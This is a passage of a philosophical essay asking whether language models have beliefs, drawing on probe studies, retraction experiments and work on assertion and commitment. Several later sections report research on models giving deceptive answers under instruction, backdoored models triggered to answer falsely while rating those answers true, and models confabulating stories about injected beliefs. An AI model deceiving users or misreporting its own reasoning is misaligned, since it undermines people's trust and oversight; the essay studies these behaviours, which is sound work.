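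Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used probes to test models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. The title refers to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, where the results were particularly encouraging. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing their activations along the direction the probe identified reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence, which requires the same verdict on sentences with the same meaning, was only moderate. This was the weakest result, and it concerns the condition where the objection is strongest. On this evidence, the internal signal is real and the model uses it, but we can't assume that it stays fixed when the answers change.

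What researchers find also depends on the probe they use. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), one type of probe scored 88.0 per cent on multiple-choice questions given to DeepSeek-R1, while a simpler linear probe scored 31.9 per cent on the same task. The better probe scored only 28.2 per cent when the researchers trained it on random labels, so it wasn't just learning the task by itself. The linear probe missed most of the information in the model, and someone who had used only that probe might have concluded that the information wasn't there.

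Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the case for internal representation is already strong. Part of their evidence comes from a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But Goldstein and Levinstein say that belief also requires robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. Even with evidence from inside a model, they think much depends on whether the model's outputs are stable enough that goals are the best explanation for them.

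Friedman and Duede (2026) note in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the Othello results looked very different when researchers labelled squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe may therefore reflect its designer's concepts. Similarly, a probe meant to detect whether a statement is true might instead have detected whether it is "widely believed by experts".

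Their main objection is that probes can't tell belief from *acceptance*, the attitude of a lawyer who takes his client's innocence for granted in court. An accepted claim also affects what a system outputs, fits with other claims and can turn up across many subjects, so it could meet much the same conditions as a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation. A belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the practical stakes alone, while acceptance can change with the stakes. Probes also can't easily detect *fragmented* belief, in which different contexts bring out different beliefs. To draw either distinction, researchers have to watch what a model does in many settings.

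I think this objection is right about probes used on their own, since a reading taken in one context can't show what would happen in another. But probes can still be useful, because researchers can take readings in many contexts. They could track a probe for "the Moon landing happened" while a user argues against it, and see whether the reading falls before the model concedes, afterwards, or not at all. Smolin and Wilder's study also partly provides the behavioural test that Friedman and Duede want. Their prompts made a missed case of kidney disease between two and 19 times as bad as a needless screening, and GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions changed roughly as they should if the stakes had affected its decision threshold but not its belief. That looks more like belief than acceptance, although the stakes were imaginary.

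### When would a model have an avowal gap?

If a model's beliefs can differ from its answers, a model could in principle resemble the student who sincerely says that she is doing well in biology but avoids all evidence about her grades. Her case involves an avowal gap because her words and her behavior are each consistent. She gives the same answer to everyone who asks, and her steady avoidance suggests that she believes otherwise. If she had told half her friends that she was failing, we would describe her as torn, or in between like Geraldine.

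A mismatch between two responses is not enough to show that a model does not believe what it says. Researchers would have to establish how the model answers across many changes of wording and order that don't affect the meaning, then separately identify the assumptions behind its other behaviour. For a claim about goldfish, that behaviour might include the training schedules it writes, the conclusions it draws in an essay on fish and the bets it recommends.

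| Direct answers | Other behaviour | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily "months" | Steadily fits "months" | The model believes what it states |
| Steadily "seconds" | Steadily fits "months" | An avowal gap |
| Change with the wording | Steadily fits "months" | A belief that the model reports unreliably |
| Steadily "seconds" | Follows no pattern | A fixed reply with no settled belief behind it |
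| Change with the wording | Follows no pattern | In between, or no belief |

Researchers can separate these possibilities by asking the question in more wordings. If the goldfish model says "seconds" to one phrasing and "months" to most others, its apparent conflict with its own training schedules will shrink as they add wordings. If there is an avowal gap, the conflict will remain. Researchers also have to hold the context fixed, as Cooney and colleagues require for lies. They can do this by copying a conversation and ending one copy with the direct question and the other with the task.

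Several findings that look like avowal gaps fail this test. The weaker models systematically reported a probability and then held back from a favourable bet, but Smolin and Wilder point out that caution about losses could explain this, and a cautious person may believe exactly the probability she states. In Freedman and Toni's mismatches, the attribute that drove the choice was often clear, but the stated reasons generally changed too much between versions to count as settled avowals. When a model lies under pressure, as MASK tries to detect, its statement isn't an avowal because it isn't sincere.

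Llama-3-8B's early layers are a more interesting candidate for a belief behind the answers. If they register that a statement is false and the model affirms it anyway, the network contains a contrary state of some kind. But *Understanding Large Language Models* adds that, later in processing, either the information is lost or a linear probe can no longer read it. If it is lost before it affects anything, it fails the condition of use and is unlike what the biology student knows about her grades. A convincing case would need evidence that the early signal guides the model's other behaviour even while its direct answers contradict it.

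Such a case could plausibly arise from training. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for answering "a few seconds" whenever a user asked about goldfish memory, and changed nothing else. The model might then give that answer under any wording and still write sensible schedules for training goldfish over several weeks. We would predict almost everything else it did about goldfish by assuming it believes that their memories last much longer. A commitment theorist could still insist that the model believes its steady answer and that the schedules are lapses, like Ben's drive to the closed bridge.

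## Can a speaker be committed to a claim without asserting it stably?

On Monday, Nadia tells her friend that the last train leaves at 23:40. On Tuesday, she tells him 23:20. He can complain that she has contradicted herself only if Monday's claim still counts on Tuesday. A commitment theorist can use this point to defend the idea that a model believes its changing answers. A commitment is a *normative status*, which means that it makes some conduct right and other conduct wrong, as a debt does. A speaker who breaks a commitment still has it. On this view, a model that says yes about goldfish in one conversation and no in another is committed to both answers, and it can still be a believer even though its inconsistency is a fault.

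Brandom distinguishes what is impossible for an object from what is wrong for a speaker, as Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain in *The Testimony Gap*. An object can't be wholly copper and wholly aluminium, but a person can claim that it is both, though she would be wrong to do so. Brandom also resists defining norms by what people tend to do. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) quotes his worry that such definitions lose the difference between "what is done and what is correct". If being committed to *p* only meant reliably saying *p*, then saying not-*p* would show that a speaker was less committed, and nobody could accuse her of breaking a commitment.

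A speaker who makes a claim is committed to it and to whatever follows from it, and can end that commitment by withdrawing the claim. If Nadia says on Tuesday, "I've checked, and it's 23:20 after all", she has changed her mind without contradicting herself. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a similar rule to mark models' replies. A reply contains a contradiction only if it makes two incompatible claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, and withdraws neither. For example, a reply contradicts itself if it identifies an ancient vessel as a bronze *zun* and then gives "bronze *ding*" as its final answer. The goldfish model withdrew neither of its answers, so if one speaker gave both, that speaker is still committed to both.

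This avoids the problem of arbitrariness, since neither answer has to be the model's one real belief. But it doesn't show that models have commitments at all. Two road signs can show different distances to Leeds without either sign being committed to anything.

### What it takes to be held to a claim

Some statuses, such as a banknote's value, depend only on how people treat the thing that has them. But to have a commitment, someone must be able to do something that would count as keeping or breaking it. That is why a baby can inherit a house but can't promise to sell it.

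Critics can therefore argue that a speaker is committed to *p* only if others can hold it to *p*, which requires the speaker to be able to recognise when another claim conflicts with *p*, retract one of the two, and adjust whatever depended on the retracted claim. People can record the claims of a speaker that lacks these abilities, but the record doesn't affect what the speaker does. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes algorithms in roughly this way, as producing outputs that lead people to keep score while keeping none themselves.

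Sparrow and Flenady repeat Brandom's example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run, so the child doesn't grasp what the claim involves and can't really mean it.

Critics require an ability, and people often fail to use abilities they have. A politician who never admits a mistake is still committed to what he says, because he *could* admit one. Occasional failures by a model would therefore be weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Continued failure after somebody had pointed out the conflict would be stronger evidence.

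### A model faces its earlier answer

Suppose a user asks a model whether goldfish can remember things for months, and it says yes. The user then pastes in a reply from the day before, in which the same model said goldfish remember things for only a few seconds, and asks it to retract one of the two claims.

The model first has to recognise the conflict. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which models read contradictory statements about the positions of imaginary places and could either infer a position or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o caught the contradiction 15 per cent of the time and the reasoning model o4-mini nearly 99 per cent, a large improvement between two models that are now old. The goldfish conflict should be easier to recognise because the user has pointed it out.

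Models do worse when the prompt doesn't point out a conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed incompatible statements in texts of about 1,000 words and asked questions that either statement would answer. The models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt had told them to reply with only a name, but when the researchers removed that instruction in some of the tests, the models still didn't mention most conflicts. A model may register a conflict without mentioning it.

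The model also has to treat the earlier answer as its own. Its only record of the previous day's conversation is the pasted text, which the user could have altered. It might reasonably reply that *if* it said goldfish remember for "a few seconds", it was wrong, as someone with amnesia might say about an old letter in her own handwriting. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tended to keep their first answer when they received contrary advice, but not when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. A model might therefore give up a pasted answer more readily than one it has just written. That would be a poor reason to give it up, because who gave an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct.

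Next, the model has to choose which claim to retract. Researchers could test whether it chooses for a reason by running the exchange twice, once with the "yes" answer pasted in and once with the "no" answer. A model that weighs the evidence should keep the same claim both times. If it always drops the pasted claim, its final answer will be "months" in one run and "seconds" in the other.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe one version of the commitment account on which asserting *p* commits a speaker to withdrawing *p* in any later context where someone shows it was untrue. On that version, a speaker can honour a commitment by changing its answer, but it only has to do so when the claim turns out to be false.

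Saying "Sorry, I was wrong" isn't enough to retract a claim. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Bullshit chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce such sentences by echoing what people say, and that there are reasons to doubt that they are agents capable of apologising. Retracting a claim requires less than apologising for it, however. The speaker doesn't have to feel remorse, but it must stop relying on the claim, and researchers can check whether it does.

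Finally, the model has to work out what else should change, which is hard because withdrawing a reason doesn't always mean withdrawing the conclusion. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, and every model chose B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93.1 per cent of the time. When B had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, they kept B only 46.7 per cent of the time.

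The models seem to have treated the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B. Some written explanations left out the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. Writing a brief explanation before answering raised the 46.7 per cent to 74.5 per cent. Telling models to review the remaining evidence added only about three percentage points on average across this task and three others. Training on one task helped a lot with that task but did not reliably help with the others. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading systems. Still, they suggest that knowing when to drop a claim is a separate skill from being willing to drop it, and that models can learn it to some extent.

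### Conflicts within and between conversations

The commitment theorist's reply is strongest when both conflicting claims appear in one conversation. The model then has its earlier claim in its input, nobody needs to prove who made it, and even someone who treats each conversation as a separate believer has to count one speaker. When the claims appear in different conversations, the model can't detect the conflict unless someone brings in the other answer.

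In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) show how much the two situations can differ. They collected wrong answers that a model contradicted when questioned separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then put the wrong answer back into the model's reply and let the model continue writing. Three small models retracted between 1.5 and 26 per cent of these answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because those models often retract what they have written.

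They also trained a probe on unrelated questions to estimate, from a model's internal state just after an answer, whether the model treated the answer as correct. The probe predicted retractions better than it predicted whether the answer was true. Pushing that state towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of the time, and pushing it the other way almost stopped them from retracting. This helps the commitment theorist, because it suggests that a retraction can depend on something like the model's assessment of its answer rather than being just a polite phrase. But the assessment often disagreed with the same model's answers in a separate conversation, which showed that the model had the knowledge needed to correct the mistake. That knowledge had little effect in the original conversation.

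Some of this would change if a chatbot had memory between conversations, for example if its operator stored its earlier claims and added the relevant ones to each new prompt.

| | Same conversation | Earlier answer pasted in | Earlier answer in stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model gave it | Its own words are in the text | The user's copy | The operator's record |
| Can the model find the conflict without the user's help? | Yes | No | Yes, if the record includes the relevant claim |
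| If each conversation has its own believer, who gave it? | The same believer | A different one | A different one, unless shared memory makes them one |

With such a record, the user could hold the model to yesterday's answer, much as Nadia's friend holds her to Monday's. But a record can also make answers steadier merely because the model tends to keep its first answer. One user might then hear "months" every time and another "seconds" every time. Each would find the chatbot consistent, and the conflict would remain unless something compared the two records.

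### Can a chatbot assert anything?

The commitment theorist's reply assumes that the model's answers are assertions. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert. The speaker's outputs must have a *descriptive function*, meaning roughly that their purpose is to convey how things are, and those it interacts with must be able to *sanction* it, meaning penalise it for breaking the norms of assertion. A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the first requirement, because its outputs only have to be likely continuations. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think these models still can't be sanctioned.

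Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain why. Sanctioning a speaker involves three things: listeners track its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on their ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, which would probably require being conscious or caring about something. They compare these chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but the reports don't punish it, and its readings aren't assertions.

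If that is right, the goldfish model has made no commitments by asserting, so its two answers don't break a commitment any more than the two road signs do. Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position. They point out that chatbots defend, explain and retract their claims, which the thermometer cannot do. They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day. The toddler may not fully understand the word or care about being believed, but is on the way to asserting something. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion*, which has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only partly.

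Proto-assertion fits the evidence on retraction quite well, since models show the relevant abilities unevenly, but it complicates the commitment theorist's reply. Williams and Bayne quote Green and Michel, who doubt that anything can be a promise or an assertion "to some degree". One could answer that parents hold a four-year-old to only some promises, and to more as the child grows up. But if commitments come in degrees, saying *p* is no longer enough to commit a speaker to *p*, because commitment also depends on how well the speaker can answer for that claim.

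Others set different conditions for assertion. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that asserting something involves being able to respect the listener, which means taking proper account of his purpose in asking and acting accordingly. Such respect must be mutual, and since we don't owe it to present models, Almotahari concludes that they don't have it. A defender of chatbots could reply that a model trained to be helpful already fits its answers to what the user wants to know. The disagreement would then be about whether this amounts to respect, and changing answers have little bearing on that question. Sparrow and Flenady use Brandom himself to argue against machine assertion. In their view, a speaker must be able to take responsibility for its words, and machines can't be held responsible for anything. They conclude that a machine's output gives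 us a reason to believe something only if people accept responsibility for it.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that a company answers for its chatbot only in some cases. If a shopping assistant orders socks when the customer asked for chocolate, the customer can complain to the shop. A company also has to answer for a chatbot that makes racist remarks or never gets better at its job. But if an assistant that is still learning about its owner wrongly says that a film starts at eight, Löhr argues that the company isn't answerable for that statement. The user wants whoever made the claim to account for it, and nobody seems able to. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to chatbots or say that they don't really speak, and prefers the first option.

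Löhr's example depends on a product that continues to learn after the sale. A company that trains a model and then freezes its weights has a weaker excuse, although it still can't foresee every answer. But shifting responsibility to the company wouldn't help someone who identifies belief with commitment. If the company, rather than the model, is committed to the claim that goldfish forget within seconds, then on the commitment view the company believes this, even if it has never considered the question.

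### Do rules of consistency apply to models?

A toaster isn't inconsistent, because nobody expects it to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues call such things *arational*, whereas an *irrational* person is subject to rational norms and breaks them. The commitment theorist needs the goldfish model to be irrational rather than arational.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the model's training. Internet text often contradicts itself, so a model trained only to predict it does nothing wrong by reproducing both sides. But if further training also rewards truthful answers, the model's internal states may acquire the function of being true. Contradictory states would then be a fault, because they can't all be true.

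They extend the argument to degrees of belief with a measure called the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between a speaker's credences and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose a model gives the goldfish claim a credence of 0.6 and its denial 0.6 as well. Whichever is true, its score is

$$(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.52$$

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.50, which is better because lower scores mean greater accuracy. The model could therefore get closer to the truth without learning anything about goldfish, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to avoid credences like the model's original ones.

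Hofweber and colleagues apply this only to beliefs held at the same time. They think norms for revising beliefs don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model that doesn't perceive the world. That seems too strict, since they accept that people get evidence by learning from others, and a prompt can contain a report from a reliable source. Park and colleagues' selection task also has a clear right answer once B has lost priority.

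Whether the norm covers answers given on different days depends on what counts as the believer. The answers should agree if the believer is the model's weights, but they can differ without breaking the norm if each conversation has its own believer. Even a clear contradiction is hard to interpret, because the model may simply be reproducing inconsistent text accurately rather than failing to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues describe related work in which researchers trained a model on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which they take as a sign that rational norms have some effect. However, the model's ability to update its beliefs fell far short of the ideal.

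#### Moore's paradox as a test

A speaker who is subject to the norms of assertion should be able to apply them to other speakers. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Moore's sentences. The models mostly gave the same judgements when the sentences were reworded, so they hadn't just memorised a form of words. The researchers also described situations involving a character called Robin. They asked each model what Robin would probably say in each situation and, separately, which situations could explain a given sentence.

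In one situation, Robin has good evidence that *p* but believes not-*p*. Most models expected her to assert not-*p*, following the rule that one should assert only what one believes, and ruled out "*p*, but I don't believe that *p*". But when they judged that sentence as listeners, many of the same models thought Robin could well have said it in that situation. Reasoning made this inconsistency worse. Depending on the model family, models accepted the sentence as listeners in 2 to 34 per cent of the situations where they had ruled it out for Robin when they did not use reasoning, and in 27 to 58 per cent when they did. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning.

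A norm still binds a speaker who learned it from a textbook, just as someone who has only read about contracts can still sign one. The finding that the models didn't use the same norm in both roles is more serious, because holding somebody to a claim requires working out what it commits them to. The study doesn't show how well models follow the norm in their own assertions, because all the questions were about Robin.

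### What the reply costs

People usually attribute beliefs to predict and explain what others will do. If Nadia believes that the last train leaves at 23:40, her friend can expect her to leave the party in time to catch it. The commitment theorist's reply may not allow such predictions. If no amount of instability can cancel a commitment, then we can't predict from the goldfish model's commitments to both "months" and "seconds" which it will say next, or what schedule it will recommend for training a goldfish.

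Someone who never pays a debt still owes the money, but the lender can't plan on receiving it. Knowing what people owe helps us predict what they will do only because most people pay most of their debts. Commitments likewise help us predict people because people generally keep them and tend to correct themselves when someone points out a lapse.

A commitment theorist could accept that a speaker's beliefs determine what we may criticise it for, and that predicting its behaviour requires something else, such as a latent belief inferred from many responses. That position is consistent, but "the model believes that goldfish remember for months" would then mean only that we can fault the model if they don't, which is much less than most people mean by it.

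The other option is to require more of a committed speaker. Imagine two models that have each given conflicting answers about how long goldfish remember things. When a user points out the conflict, one model gives up "seconds", revises the training schedule it had written, and says "months" when the question is reworded later. The other apologises and says "months", but goes back to "seconds" when the original wording returns. If breaking a commitment never counts against having it, both models were equally committed all along. Yet only the first model's commitment helps us predict anything, and only after the challenge, because its first answer also depended on how the user phrased the question.

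## Do models stand by their answers when they reconsider them?

A commitment theorist who wants a stricter standard could count only the claims a speaker *reflectively endorses*, meaning those she stands by after considering the reasons for and against. Suppose Nadia says that the last train leaves at 23:40, then stops and says, "No, sorry, 23:20." We wouldn't say that she briefly believed the train left at 23:40, because she just misspoke. Counting only endorsed claims separates slips like this from a speaker's considered view.

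Models produce something like slips too, because sampling can pick an answer to which the model gives a low probability. In one experiment, Shkolnikov had an external random process choose between a fixed true answer and a fixed false one, so the transcript could contain a false report that the model's preferences played no part in producing. It would be odd to call that report the model's belief, and a theorist who requires endorsement for belief doesn't have to.

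### Too demanding, and possibly endless

People believe many things they have never reflected on. A man who reaches for the light switch in his kitchen believes that it's on the left, though he hasn't weighed the evidence. The theorist can reply that the man *would* endorse the claim if he thought about it. But reflection can change a view as well as reveal one, as it does for Marley-Payne's businessman, whose snap judgements of people are better than his considered ones. A safer position is that endorsement is enough for belief but not necessary. The man's belief about the switch then needs some other explanation, so the theorist can no longer say that all belief consists in this kind of commitment.

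Reflection doesn't reliably improve a model's answers either. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model answers a question several times, writes a critique of its answers and then answers again. This improved results on TruthfulQA but worsened them on another set of questions, HotpotQA. It tended to help on questions that people find difficult, and to introduce mistakes where the model had reliably been right from the start.

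The other objection is that an endorsement is just one more answer. The goldfish model may say yes when we ask whether it stands by "months", and also say yes when we ask in different words whether it stands by "seconds". We would then need a further endorsement to decide between them, and so on without end.

The regress is harmless if further reconsideration stops making a difference. Let *a* be the chance that a model that has said yes says yes again after reconsidering, and *b* the chance that one that has said no switches to yes. If $y_n$ is the share of yes answers after *n* rounds, then

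$$y_{n+1} = b + (a-b)\,y_n$$

Suppose one wording initially gets 95 per cent yes answers and another gets 5 per cent. Let *a* be the chance that a yes stays yes when the model reconsiders, and *b* the chance that a no becomes yes. If *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.90, the shares of yes answers are 98 and 90 per cent after one round and 98 and 97 per cent after two, so the model settles on yes from either starting point. But if *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.02, the shares are 93 and 7 per cent after one round and still 80 and 20 per cent after ten, because the model mostly keeps its first answer. In both cases the model stands by 98 per cent of its yes answers, so a check has to include no answers as well to tell the cases apart. It also has to vary the wording of the request to reconsider, because *a* and *b* may depend on that wording.

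### Does thinking first change the verdict?

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, from May 2026, compared five frontier models' verdicts with and without reasoning, keeping each model's weights the same. Each model judged 100 moral scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, three times in each mode, and named the ethical theory behind each verdict. The table compares the majority answers. Its last two columns are counts out of ten, without and then with reasoning.

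| Model | Average reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Named theory changed | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts | Demographic sets with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 10, 9 | 1, 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 9, 9 | 1, 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 9, 9 | 2, 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 10, 9 | 3, 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 10, 10 | 2, 1 |

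Most verdicts stayed the same between modes. Some of the changes are probably noise, since verdicts also varied on up to seven of the 100 scenarios when the same mode was repeated. Claude's steadiness is less impressive than it looks, because its 33 tokens of reasoning amount to only a sentence or two. Gemini's "instant" setting still allowed a little reasoning, so its two modes were not fully distinct.

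Paraphrase agreement of 0.90 to 1.00 is encouraging, but ten pairs are very few. A model whose answers matched on only three quarters of such pairs overall would still match on nine or ten out of ten about a quarter of the time. For the same reason, we can learn almost nothing from the drop from ten to nine in two models.

Each demographic set contained three versions of one story, which differed in a detail such as a person's nationality or religion. With reasoning, three models gave conflicting verdicts less often, and the other two did so no more often. We would expect this if reflection reduced the influence of irrelevant details, but the improvement was only one or two sets per model. Some of the details, such as criminal history, could also be relevant to a moral verdict.

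In all five models, the theory that the model named changed more often than its verdict. On the view that endorsing a claim means standing by it for a reason, a model that keeps its verdict but changes its justification has endorsed less than it seems to. But the named theory also varied between repeats in the same mode, on four to 22 scenarios. And no model saw its first answer, so the study compares two fresh answers and doesn't show whether a model would withdraw one of them.

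### Answers that models disown

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) showed models two of their own earlier responses to the same scenario, without saying who had written them, and asked which they would be more likely to produce. The model had written one response under an instruction to state a falsehood, and a second model had flagged it as deceptive. The other response was written without that instruction and was not flagged. GPT-OSS-20B chose the deceptive response at most 8 per cent of the time in any comparison. Qwen3-32B chose it 9 per cent of the time on one set of ethical scenarios, 31 per cent on another, and 56 per cent on MASK's disinformation items, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

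The models mostly disowned their deceptive responses, but only in the sense of predicting that they would not typically write them. The question came without the instruction to lie, so the honest response was a good forecast. Asad and colleagues also trained Qwen on unethical choices. It then picked the deceptive response 48 and 74 per cent of the time on the two sets of scenarios, yet still recognised at least 95 per cent of those responses as deceptive. Predicting that one would say something is different from endorsing it.

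In another check, closer to reconsideration, they put a model's earlier answer in a fresh conversation, without the original instruction, and asked the model how likely it was to be true. Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash gave average ratings between 0.16 and 0.56 to deceptive answers that nobody had asked for, and between 0.77 and 0.81 to their other answers. The low ratings therefore didn't depend on the conversation that had produced the answers.

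A model may also be ready to argue for an answer that it rates as false. Asad and colleagues told Qwen to give a credible falsehood with maximum certainty. On the first set of scenarios, it rated its deceptive answers at 0.85 for how firmly it could defend them and 0.05 for truth. They call the 0.85 rating "commitment", but it is more about skill in argument than about being answerable for the truth.

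The regress returns in their last experiment, which used models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average truth ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of them, the ratings were no better than chance at separating false answers from the correct ones it gave without the trigger. The trigger had changed both the answer and the model's rating of it, so asking "Is that true?" in the same conversation would not have exposed the problem.

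### Defending an answer one never gave

People sometimes endorse views they have just rejected. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then came away from the questionnaire and reversed the meaning of two statements. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked people to read out and explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. This *choice blindness* extended to strong opinions, as people also missed 31 per cent of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale.

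Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that an attitude someone can reverse so easily isn't real, because that would mean half the Swedish population has no attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day. Their result counts against treating giving reasons on request as endorsement, since many people gave fluent reasons for views they had rejected minutes earlier.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on 15 language models. Each model chose the better of two replies, and the experimenter then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false report at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. But the models could reread their choice in the conversation, whereas Hall's participants had only their memories to check against a doctored page. When the conversation contained the earlier choice without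 the reasons for it, four models accepted the false report significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) gave six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters requests such as a haiku about a cellphone. Without changing the text, Ou altered the models' internal activity to introduce a different topic, such as a quark. When asked to quote their request, the models gave the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Even when a warning named the true topic, the four models whose poems Ou could score wrote about that topic alone in under 5 per cent of runs. One model often explained the conflict by inventing a story, for example that the user had asked for one topic and then corrected it to another.

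When Hall and colleagues changed the record but left people's memories intact, the people often followed the record. Ou instead changed the models' internal state, and the models followed that even though the record was intact. In both experiments, the explanations fitted whichever source the speaker had followed. Most speakers don't face this kind of tampering, and Ou leaves open whether frontier models would notice it. But the experiments show why a speaker can't find a fault by consulting the source that contains it, which is a good reason to start each reconsideration afresh.

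### Can developers train endorsement?

Developers can train models to answer more consistently. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had a model answer a question, then trained it to give the same answer when the prompt also contained an irrelevant cue, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong option. Another version trained the model to have matching internal activity on the two prompts. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to follow such cues. Because the model is trained towards its own original answer, which may be wrong, the method doesn't teach it which answers are true. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question.

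A model can satisfy a demand for agreement in a useless way. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that training purely for consistency led a model to give every question the same answer, such as "yes". The remedy was to penalise wrong answers as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

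Here training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, and *λ* sets how much accuracy counts. Without the second term, a model could pass every paraphrase test by answering yes to every question, including both "Is the lung normal?" and "Is the lung abnormal?", without endorsing either answer.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models so that what they say about themselves agrees with what they do. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe how it handles certain kinds of request, and another model used the description to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36 per cent of them before training and 92 per cent after they trained its descriptions to fit its behaviour. The researchers also trained the behaviour to fit unchanged descriptions, which is more like keeping a commitment. This cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15 to 0.5 per cent. Agreement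 could be empty here too, because without safeguards models often drifted towards saying that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is too vague to rule anything out.

Training can also make a claim affect much more than direct answers. For each of several false claims, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3.3 70B model that had the claim in its system prompt with one trained on 40,000 invented documents supporting it. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Both models often used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. When told to answer according to what it actually believed, the prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained model usually kept it. In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, longer reasoning made little difference to trained-in claims.

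That is far more than uniform output. The claims came from training, but that doesn't disqualify them as beliefs, since people also get beliefs from books. It is less reassuring that the document-trained models usually kept their false claims when a second model pointed out real contradictions. Someone who stands by a claim because of the reasons for it should give it up when there are better reasons against it. Perhaps it was reasonable for the models to trust thousands of documents over one critic, but stubbornness would explain the results equally well. The trained-in claims could also hold in one task and fail in another. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text.

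### A test for endorsement

None of these experiments combines fresh starts, varied wordings and a check on what else the model does. A test of the goldfish model could combine all three as follows.

1. Ask whether goldfish remember for months in eight wordings that careful readers agree are equivalent, with "yes" meaning "months" in half of them and "seconds" in the other half. Ask each wording 25 times, always in a fresh conversation. A model that says yes to everything will then contradict itself.
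2. Open new conversations in which the model sets out the reasons on both sides before answering, without seeing its first answer.
3. Take the reasons and conclusions from that round, remove any sign of who wrote them, and ask in a different wording whether the conclusion is true. Do this for both "months" and "seconds", for as many rounds as it takes the answers to settle.
4. In separate conversations, set tasks that depend on the claim without stating it, such as planning a training schedule for a goldfish.
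5. Add real evidence to some prompts and irrelevant text to others.

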